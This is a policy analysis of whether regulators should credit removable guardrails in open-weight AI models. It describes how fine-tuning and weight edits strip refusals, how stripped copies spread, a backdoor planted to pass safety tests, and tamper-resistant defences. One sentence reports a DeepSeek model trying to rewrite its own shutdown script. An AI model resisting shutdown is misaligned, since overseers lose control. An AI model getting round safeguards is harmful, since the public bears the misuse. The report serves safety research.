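# Should regulators credit safety guardrails that users can strip from released AI models?

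## Open weights, guardrails and what regulatory credit means

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and a language model has billions of them. Several large developers publish weights, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Before release, they usually train the model to decline dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Anyone who has the weights can remove that behaviour with further training.

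Regulators and courts therefore have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove should count in the developer's favour. The stakes depend partly on how capable open-weight models are. In its November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models, with the gap shrinking.

### Weights, downloads and fine-tuning

Training a large model is expensive, and the weights are the result of that training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases consist of the weights alone, while the developer withholds the training data and much of the code. Most specialists therefore avoid calling these releases "open source". A user who downloads the weights could not rebuild the model from scratch, but doesn't need to, because the finished model is already on their machine.

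The user can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts to make it draft in the house style. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, notes that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on who does it and how. Changing a model in a way that weakens its protections, whether by fine-tuning or by other means, is called tampering. The organisation that trained and released the model is the original developer, and whoever changes it afterwards is a modifier.

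The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send prompts through a website or programming interface, so it can monitor use and change the model when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. It could take down its own download page, but the copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

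### Where guardrails sit

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. For regulatory credit, the most important fact about a guardrail is where it is implemented, because that determines whether it comes with the model when someone downloads it.

Some guardrails are inside the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests until it also declines similar requests that were not in its training. The model may well still have the knowledge needed to answer them, since refusal training mainly changes which questions it will answer.

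In training-data filtering, the developer removes material on a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model learns little about it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of the image model Stable Diffusion and finds that people used the 2.x generation much less to make sexual content. The developer had filtered sexual images out of that generation's training data. Other differences between the generations may also have affected how people used them, so filtering may not explain the whole drop.

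Other guardrails run separately from the model. An output filter is software that checks a model's answers and blocks harmful ones, and many services use a similar filter on incoming prompts. Companies that run these services can also monitor accounts, which involves knowing something about their customers, looking for patterns of abuse and closing accounts when necessary. Whoever hosts the model controls these guardrails, and they don't apply to a downloaded copy. Some developers publish filters for others to use, such as Meta's Llama Guard, but Casper and colleagues describe such tools as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

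A provider's filters can make a large difference to how a model behaves, and people who download the weights get the model without them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in tests by the evaluator Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters active and 40% of the time without them.

Detachable filters are still useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that users can switch them off but lists three uses for them: they guard against accidental harm, prevent misuse by unsophisticated people, and give companies something ready-made to build into their products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, can also write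 terms of service that let them take down models modified for harmful purposes. Takedowns make harmful versions harder to find but don't affect copies that people have already saved.

Licence terms, by contrast, are only legal promises. A developer can forbid certain uses in the licence or in a separate acceptable use policy, but the software runs the same for someone who ignores the terms. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found an acceptable use policy for only 21.2% of them. About 61% had permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights to use, change and pass on the model.

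Even where a policy exists, enforcing it is hard. Chae and colleagues give several reasons:

- US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a user never agreed to and could reach only through a link.
- A permissive licence can override the policy published next to it. Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, come with such licences while Alibaba's usage policy sits elsewhere, unmentioned in the models' documentation.
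- Open-source licences rest on copyright, and copyright may not cover weights at all, because it requires a human author.
- The developer usually has no practical means of finding out what people are doing with the model.

Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used in Chinese military work.

### Three kinds of user

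Whether a guardrail helps depends on who is using the model. Three kinds of user come up throughout the debate, and many disagreements arise because people have different kinds in mind.

The as-shipped user runs the model as the developer released it, so refusal training applies in full, as does any published filter the user leaves on. Some of these users will have bad intentions but no technical skill, and some will try a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around the refusals. Users of closed models try jailbreaks too.

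The customiser changes the model for an ordinary purpose and weakens its guardrails by accident, as the law firm above could. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that small, apparently harmless changes can have this effect, and that standard evaluations often miss it. So the firm may let its clients use a weakened model, believing it still has the original protections. The people harmed may be members of the public who have never heard of the original developer.

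The stripped-model user wants a copy of a model with its guardrails removed, and either makes one or downloads one that someone else has made. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once a stripped copy has been shared, the technical difficulty of removal (the next section covers the experiments) is an obstacle only for the person who made it, because everyone else just has to find the file.

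Partnership on AI similarly separates reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed action, from deliberate misuse, which includes removing guardrails. It suggests product-safety rules for reckless use, and says misuse may call for public-safety measures outside the model, such as defences against biological weapons. One could object that this is too lenient on developers, since they put the model in the misuser's hands by publishing it.

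No one has good data on how much harm each kind of user causes. Open-weight models run on many private machines, and Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking their use among the main obstacles to managing the risk. Claims that guardrails stop most misuse, or hardly any, therefore rest on little evidence about what people do with the models.

### Five places where credit can enter

Credit means any legal or regulatory advantage a developer gains by installing a guardrail. A developer can receive it at five points, which differ enough that a person could sensibly favour credit at one and oppose it at another.

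One form of credit is permission to release the weights, where an authority counts the guardrail as a reason to grant it. Few governments have claimed the power to decide whether AI models may be released, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from US Senate negotiators that would create one. An official using that power would have to decide whether "unsafe" refers to the model as shipped or to the stripped model that will probably follow. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that a voluntary White House plan would exempt lower-cost open models from review, so the question would not arise for them.

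Credit can also mean accepting a guardrail as evidence of reasonable care. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the developer acted as a reasonable developer would have, and the developer can cite the guardrail to show that it did. The same Senate draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, which would bring this argument into federal law.

A finding that a product is not defective looks similar, but the court is examining the product rather than the developer's conduct, and a very careful developer could still ship a defective model. Here the guardrail matters as a feature of the released model, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the court considers the model at the time of release or at the time of harm, when the guardrail may be gone.

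A defence or safe harbour is stronger than either of these. Lawmakers specify a measure in advance, and a developer that shows it took the measure can escape some or all liability, even if the guardrail did nothing to prevent the harm. A judge assessing reasonable care would instead weigh the guardrail alongside everything else the developer did.

Finally, when a developer has broken a rule, the regulator can reduce the fine because the developer at least made an effort.

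Mistakes at these five points are not equally serious. A regulator that gives a guardrail too much weight when setting a fine loses some money and some deterrence, but it cannot undo the same mistake when approving a release, because no one can recall the weights. Regulators therefore have a reason to ask for better evidence when granting permission than when setting penalties.

### Requiring a guardrail and crediting it

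Whether a developer must install guardrails before publishing weights is often confused with whether having installed them should excuse the release if something goes wrong. A regulator can consistently require guardrails without accepting them as an excuse.

The main argument for requiring guardrails is that refusal training protects people who use the model as released, even if a determined person can remove it in an afternoon. The argument against letting guardrails excuse a release is that they no longer exist in stripped copies. The fact that guardrails can be removed is therefore only a weak argument against requiring them, and their benefit to ordinary users has little bearing on whether a developer should escape responsibility for what happens with stripped copies.

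The two questions do affect each other through incentives. If guardrails earn no credit and no rule requires them, a developer has less reason to pay for them, and people who use the model as shipped are less protected. Generous credit gives a developer reason to install the cheapest guardrails that qualify.

DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026, a company document with no legal force, shows that the two questions can have different answers in practice. If a model matches or beats the strongest open-weight rival in some area of risk without reaching the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must put mitigation measures in place before publishing the weights. It must also test the model without service-level safeguards. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that this reflects how downstream users could run the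 model. Filters on DeepSeek's own servers therefore don't count towards the release of weights. But refusal training remains in place when service-level safeguards are removed, so a model could still do well in that test because of a guardrail that users can later remove.

### One release: Mistral Large 4

The Paris company Mistral put the weights of its largest model on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The licence is adapted from the permissive MIT licence, and KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes it as free until the user sells hosting of the model. Even the compressed version of the model needs four high-end Nvidia chips, which keeps out casual users regardless of the guardrails.

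Mistral advertises "built-in guardrails" that distinguish defensive security work from attacks. It reports that its model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three public test sets, the highest rate it measured for any open model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest rate in the comparison, at 51%.

Three weeks earlier, when the model was available only through Mistral's own service, the company had promised vetted security partners and state authorities the same model with "reduced moderation". So Mistral, as host, could decide how much moderation each customer got. It also presented the coming download as a way for organisations to do security work under their own policies, because a provider's refusals can block legitimate research into software flaws. Some defenders will therefore have good reasons to loosen the guardrails.

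The 96.6% figure is good evidence about people who use the model as shipped, and it could reasonably support a claim that Mistral took care on their behalf. For people who customise the model or use a version with its guardrails stripped, a regulator would need a measurement taken after fine-tuning.

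## How fine-tuning removes guardrails and what removal costs

Since 2023, researchers have found that a small amount of fine-tuning usually makes a model answer requests it used to decline. Some direct edits to the weights do the same without any training. With either method, the model keeps nearly all of its knowledge. Removing guardrails now takes much less skill than it did in 2023, and thousands of models without them are publicly available to download.

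### Why refusals are fragile

A language model gains most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. If that text includes microbiology papers and security manuals, the model picks up some microbiology and some hacking. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data, and changes how the model responds to certain requests without erasing what it learned earlier.

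In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) distinguishes between a model's capability, which limits how much it could help someone prepare a terrorist attack, and its guardrails, which determine how much of that help the user gets. Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, thinks guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model.

In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused a request, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Models became much more willing to answer once the researchers removed that part. If refusal depends on something so small, a person with the weights can remove refusal and leave the rest of the model working. Closed models may well have the same weakness, but outsiders can't access their weights to exploit it.

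This is also why removal costs so much less than the original training. A model that has already learned microbiology from vast amounts of text needs very little extra training before it will answer questions about it.

### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models with extensive refusal training: GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. To measure the effect, they collected 330 harmful instructions covering eleven kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

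Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, for less than $0.20 in fees. Ten examples affected Llama-2 much less but still raised its harmfulness rate to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The test instructions did not overlap with the fine-tuning examples, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general.

The table gives harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning. The starting rates differ because the experiments used different standing instructions, and the second row shows the highest rate from several runs.

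| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Ten examples with no harmful content, written to weaken refusals | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| An ordinary set of instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| A second ordinary set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The last two rows are about customisers, such as the law firm that fine-tunes a model on its old contracts. Nobody designed those datasets to weaken guardrails. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The new training may partly overwrite the old, or many purely helpful answers may make the model less inclined to refuse. The damage varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. A company that tests its customised model on only one or two categories could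 therefore miss the problem.

Customisers who want to keep a model's refusals can preserve some of them by adding examples of refusals to their training data. When the researchers did this with one of the ordinary datasets, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was about 20%, compared with 31.8% without the added examples and 5.5% before fine-tuning. This doesn't stop people who want to remove the refusals, because they choose their own data.

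Both models are long obsolete, but *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found the same vulnerability in a DeepSeek model and in all the newer models it tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Safety under fine-tuning had not kept pace with dramatic advances in capabilities. A few months earlier, the same researchers had found that larger and more capable models can be even more vulnerable to some of these attacks.

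### Measuring the safety gap

An evaluator can find out how much a model's safety depends on a removable guardrail by measuring the safety gap, which is the model's dangerous capability after removal minus its dangerous capability as shipped. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimated this gap for two model families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, using five sizes of each, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

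The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to the model and have experts mark the answers. As far as the researchers knew, no such test existed, and publishing one would itself be risky. They therefore measured two things separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. The researchers generated 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated grader judged whether each answer complied. They measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related technical knowledge. These questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also counted only the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so they got an answer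 even where its written reply would have been a refusal.

On biology, the Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests as released and up to 95% after the guardrails were removed. Removal barely changed their accuracy, which rose with size from around 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. The guardrails had suppressed answers without erasing the knowledge, as expected from the account of refusal training above.

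The gap therefore widens as models get larger. Suppose, for simplicity, that every model complies with 5% of requests as shipped and 95% once stripped. The largest Llama model would score about 0.04 before removal and 0.81 after, a gap of 0.77. The smallest would go from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.5. If anything, this understates the difference, because random guessing would get 25% of the four-option questions right. The small model is 30 points better than guessing, and the large one is 60.

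As shipped, though, the models scored about the same regardless of size, because the larger ones refused reliably enough to offset what they knew. An evaluator who tested only the shipped versions would conclude that the 405-billion-weight model was about as safe as the smallest one. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found from developers' public documents that Meta and Alibaba had apparently evaluated their models this way, with the guardrails intact. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations. Its December 2026 policy requires testing, but with refusal training still in place.

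The study has several limitations, most of which *The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges. It tested only two model families, too few to establish a general pattern. Because of limited hardware, the researchers stripped the largest model with only one of the two methods they used on the others. Multiplying compliance by accuracy is a crude proxy, since a model that picks the right option in a biology quiz may still be useless to someone in a laboratory. The models had only conventional refusal training, so the study provides little evidence about safeguards designed to survive tampering, which the next section covers.

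Regulators also shouldn't treat a small safety gap as evidence that a model is safe. A model shipped with no guardrails has a gap of zero because there is nothing to remove. As shipped, Llama-3.3-70B complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other models in its family, which makes its gap smaller but doesn't make it any safer.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a more serious case. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and have an interest in the comparison. But if they are right, removing the guardrails from GLM-5.3 adds fairly little to what an attacker can already do with it. For a decision about releasing weights, the dangerous capability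 of the stripped model is more informative than the gap in capability between the stripped and guarded versions. The gap helps in judging how much a developer's safety claims depend on the guardrail staying in place.

### What removal takes in 2026

In May 2026, the Financial Times tried removing guardrails with the AI safety group Alice. Its article, which also appeared as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reports that the newspaper removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss. A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack, produced code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual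 abuse.

The article doesn't report compliance rates or whether the answers were accurate, so it is better evidence of how easy removal has become than of how dangerous the results are. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) also reports that removal used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removal might once have taken an informed and persistent person but is now much easier for an average one.

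Guardrails cost more to strip from larger models because the fine-tuning needs more computing power. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post summarising Anthropic's analysis, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. This second-hand figure covers a single model, but it gives a rough idea of the price near the top of the open-weight range. That price would discourage a casual user but would probably be a minor expense for a criminal group.

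Stripping guardrails can also damage a model in other ways, depending on the method. Dombrowski and colleagues had another model rate answers to a hundred harmless trivia questions. The versions stripped by fine-tuning did 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, with the smallest losses in the largest models. The method that edits the weights without training left the quality of answers about the same, so an attacker doesn't have to accept a noticeably worse model.

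Google told the Financial Times that this kind of guardrail removal is a known technical challenge for all open models, and that it tests its open models rigorously before launch. Such acknowledgments may matter in court, where liability often depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk.

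### One removal, many copies

Only the person who makes a stripped copy has to pay for the removal. If a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 cost $1,200 to make and a thousand people use it, including its maker, the cost averages $1.20 per user, and the other 999 need no technical skill.

The research firm 10a Labs mapped this supply chain on Hugging Face in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 copies per original. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Production of the compressed copies was far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52%.

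Producers made about 89 new originals a month until late 2025. Then a free tool reduced the work to a single command, and output rose to about 338 a month. Some of the new producers may be hobbyists who couldn't have done the work before.

Other counts differ, largely because they measure different things:

- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, 25 of them with more than a million downloads each. Their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is a Mistral model that its developer released without moderation mechanisms.
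- The creator of the removal tool told the Financial Times in May that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. 10a Labs' monthly figures imply only about 1,500 new originals by every method between the tool's release and early March. Either the larger number includes repackaged copies or production accelerated sharply in the spring.
- Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating removed guardrails in July 2026. Uploaders choose their own tags, so this count misses models that nobody labelled.

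These figures don't measure the number of users, because one person can download a model many times and automated systems download models too. It is still safe to conclude that stripped versions of popular open-weight models are easy to find.

Most stripped models are fairly small. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights made up 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data, since they run comfortably on a laptop or a home graphics card. Because the safety gap grows with size, the typical stripped model is much less dangerous than the count alone might suggest. The larger exceptions matter more, and stripped versions of one, GLM-5.3, were on Hugging Face by the autumn. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, level with the best closed models of six to seven months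 earlier.

Taking down stripped copies has a limited effect. In early October Hugging Face removed a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, but Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped version of the model. The platform's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, though a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either. 10a Labs points out that even after a host removes a model, repackaged copies survive under other accounts and on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had already spread to five other platforms.

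10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a model stripped of its guardrails. New projects appeared at about 30 a month in mid-2024 and at 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before the one-command removal tool existed, and coincided with the growth of a service that makes downloaded models easy to install. The timing can't prove the cause, but it suggests that developers care more about convenient packaging than about how hard the guardrails were to remove.

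Some guardrails help mainly by making removal harder. If removal took a month of skilled work instead of ten minutes, that would deter most hobbyists and delay the first stripped copy, and the delay could be valuable for a model with new capabilities. But once one group does the work and uploads the result, everyone else can download it for free, as before. Businesses may also be willing to pay for removal. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model for its own service, after which other people made 73 repackaged copies of it.

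Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged in an interview with Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's guardrails themselves, but he distinguished that from offering stripped models to everyone without restriction. That distinction puts some responsibility on hosting platforms, regardless of how much credit the original developer gets for its guardrails.

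### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

Fine-tuning can also weaken the guardrails of closed models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than Llama-2 in the 2023 ten-example test, and the company's checks on uploaded data flagged none of the harmful examples. The FAR.AI researchers later weakened the safeguards of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through the providers' own fine-tuning services. A regulator who denied credit to open-weight developers because fine-tuning removes guardrails would have to explain why closed models with a fine-tuning service should be treated differently.

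The provider can intervene at several points. It sees the data before training starts and can reject it. Qi and colleagues found that the moderation tools of the time caught only a minority of their harmful examples, while GPT-4 caught all of them, so better screening was possible. The provider can also add examples of refusals to the customer's data. Adding a hundred of these reduced the harmfulness rate after an attack with a hundred harmful examples from 91.8% to 23.0%, though the model remained much less safe than it was originally.

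Neither measure is reliable against a careful attacker. None of the screening tools, including GPT-4, flagged the ten innocuous-looking examples that raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%. Testing the finished model can also fail. Qi and colleagues showed that a customer could produce a model that mostly behaves well in a safety test but misbehaves when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Inspecting customers' data also raises privacy concerns, because some customers bring confidential material to the provider.

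A provider that hosts a fine-tuned model can still monitor its use, apply filters and ban users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that developers can't apply these measures universally after publishing the weights. When Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results, the company could change its service for every customer at once.

The provider of a closed model also keeps the weights, so a customer who strips the model can use the altered version only through an account and has no file to share. Anyone else who wants to misuse the model must either repeat the work where the provider can monitor it or persuade the first customer to share an account that the provider can close. Each removal therefore serves far fewer people than it would with an open model, even though the closed model may be just as easy to strip.

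Providers need to use these advantages, because a closed model whose provider never monitors its fine-tuning customers is in some ways not much safer than an open one. Anthropic's researchers report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards running, but the Financial Times notes that technically skilled groups have bypassed the safeguards of the most advanced closed models.

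### How much harm stripped models have caused

The studies above measure refusals, knowledge, uploads and downloads. None of them measures harm, so they do not prove that stripped models are already causing serious damage.

The surveys of applications come closest. 10a Labs classed 411 of its 1,643 GitHub projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing guardrails. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks) in total, or seven each on average, so many may have hardly any users. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Common uses included malicious code, hacking and erotic role-play, which sometimes involved children. The sexual material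 involving children is a serious harm in itself, and the study gives good reason to think it is happening, but it doesn't estimate how much there is or how many people are affected.

The evidence on cyberattacks is thinner. According to Vonk's summary, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, managed 56. GLM-5.3 would therefore be a plausible source if stripped open-weight models were to cause a wave of attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

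By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people had begun calling "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. The post mentions a suspected theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but notes that hacks have been common in the crypto industry for so long that they are a poor indicator of new harm. A vulnerability disclosure also doesn't show whether an attacker exploited the flaw or which model they used.

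The main difficulty is attributing harm to stripped models, because they run on private machines and the code or text they produce carries no reliable sign of its origin. A lack of publicly attributed attacks would therefore be expected whether stripped models were causing little harm or a good deal of harm that nobody had traced. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, since a catastrophe would be hard to miss, but it is little evidence about ordinary fraud and hacking.

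Even a confirmed case would not show how much the missing guardrail had contributed. The attacker might have found the same information in a textbook or got it by jailbreaking the unmodified model. In the pilot of a benchmark that Hadley directs, almost a third of responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity even though the models' guardrails were in place. That is far more than the 5% compliance in the Llama-3 study, though the two used different models and questions. Some people also download stripped models for security research or because they dislike refusals, and never harm anyone. The tool's creator told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". To estimate the harm from removal, researchers would need to compare what attackers achieved with stripped models with what the same attackers could have done without them, and no one has yet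 found a way to observe either.

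## Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Ordinary refusal training is easy to remove, so researchers have looked for tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to keep working after someone modifies a model's weights. Most attempts add these safeguards to a model that already has dangerous knowledge, and independent testers have broken nearly all of them. Removing dangerous material from the data before training begins has worked better, although the evidence comes from small models and attackers with modest resources.

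### Hiding a capability and never creating it

A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it never learned the answer, or because training hid knowledge it still has. The two cases can look the same in an ordinary test, but fine-tuning distinguishes them. Hidden knowledge tends to return quickly, because the new training only has to restore access to it. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it and needs the material to do so.

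O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite earlier research that compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around capabilities that stay intact. Refusal training fits that description, and on the evidence so far, so does most of what researchers call unlearning.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model forget a chosen subject. The developer supplies dangerous texts on that subject, along with ordinary texts. The training disrupts how the model handles the dangerous texts, for example by scrambling its internal activity or pushing its predictions towards random guesses, and is meant to preserve its performance on the ordinary ones.

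*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning could reverse most of the effect of an unlearning method called RMU. RMU cut the score of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights from 70.5% to 31.2% on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice test from the safety-gap study. Guessing would get 25%. The model's general knowledge hardly suffered. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the average score rose back to 64.9%. With a second method, LLMU, it rose from 29.9% before the attacks to 61.3% after them.

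An attacker may not need dangerous data to undo a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a related technique that reroutes a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. It quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. People customising a model could therefore restore the suppressed knowledge by accident.

Each step of fine-tuning makes one small update to the model's weights based on a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps have consistently been enough to undo the best unlearning methods.

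### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer starts with a model that has a safeguard, which doesn't have to be durable. The developer then simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how dangerous the attacked version is, and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks are less effective. The developer repeats this cycle hundreds of times.

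TAR has to trade off two aims, staying safe after an attack and keeping ordinary ability. In simplified notation, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise:

a × danger(attack(θ)) + b × damage(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The first term is the danger remaining in the attacked model, averaged over many simulated attacks, and the second is the ordinary ability that the unattacked model has lost. The numbers a and b set how much each term counts. When the goal is to restrict knowledge, "danger" is low if the attacked model's next-word predictions on dangerous text remain uncertain. "Damage" is low if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text has changed little. Without the second term, a developer could make any model safe by overwriting its weights with random numbers.

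The simulated attacks in training lasted 64 steps, while most of the attacks in the final tests lasted 500. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the three parts of the proxy test. The scores after attack are averages.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Other knowledge, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
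| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Unlike RMU, TAR kept the model's scores on dangerous knowledge fairly close to what guessing would produce. But it also lowered scores on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few commercial developers would want to accept if their competitors didn't.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR's resistance also varied against attacks it had not been trained on, which is a serious weakness in a safeguard for open weights because attackers can choose their method.

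### Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

Another approach is to try to make the model useless to anyone who fine-tunes it on harmful data. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents one version, called SEAM.

At every step, training moves the weights in a direction that reduces the model's errors on the current examples. That direction comes from a quantity known as the gradient. In most models, the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples have enough in common that a model can get better at harmful answers without getting worse at anything else. SEAM trains the model to minimise:

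similarity(harmful gradient, ordinary gradient)

The gradients for harmful answers and general competence point in roughly opposite directions, so each training step towards harmful answers also makes the model less competent overall. SEAM adds an unlearning component that forces an attacker to take more steps, which damages the model further. It also trains the model on refusals to keep the unlearning from ruining it before any attack.

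SEAM only slightly lowered Llama-2-7b's average score on four standard tests, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples, weak attacks left it mostly harmless, while the strongest pushed its average score below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests.

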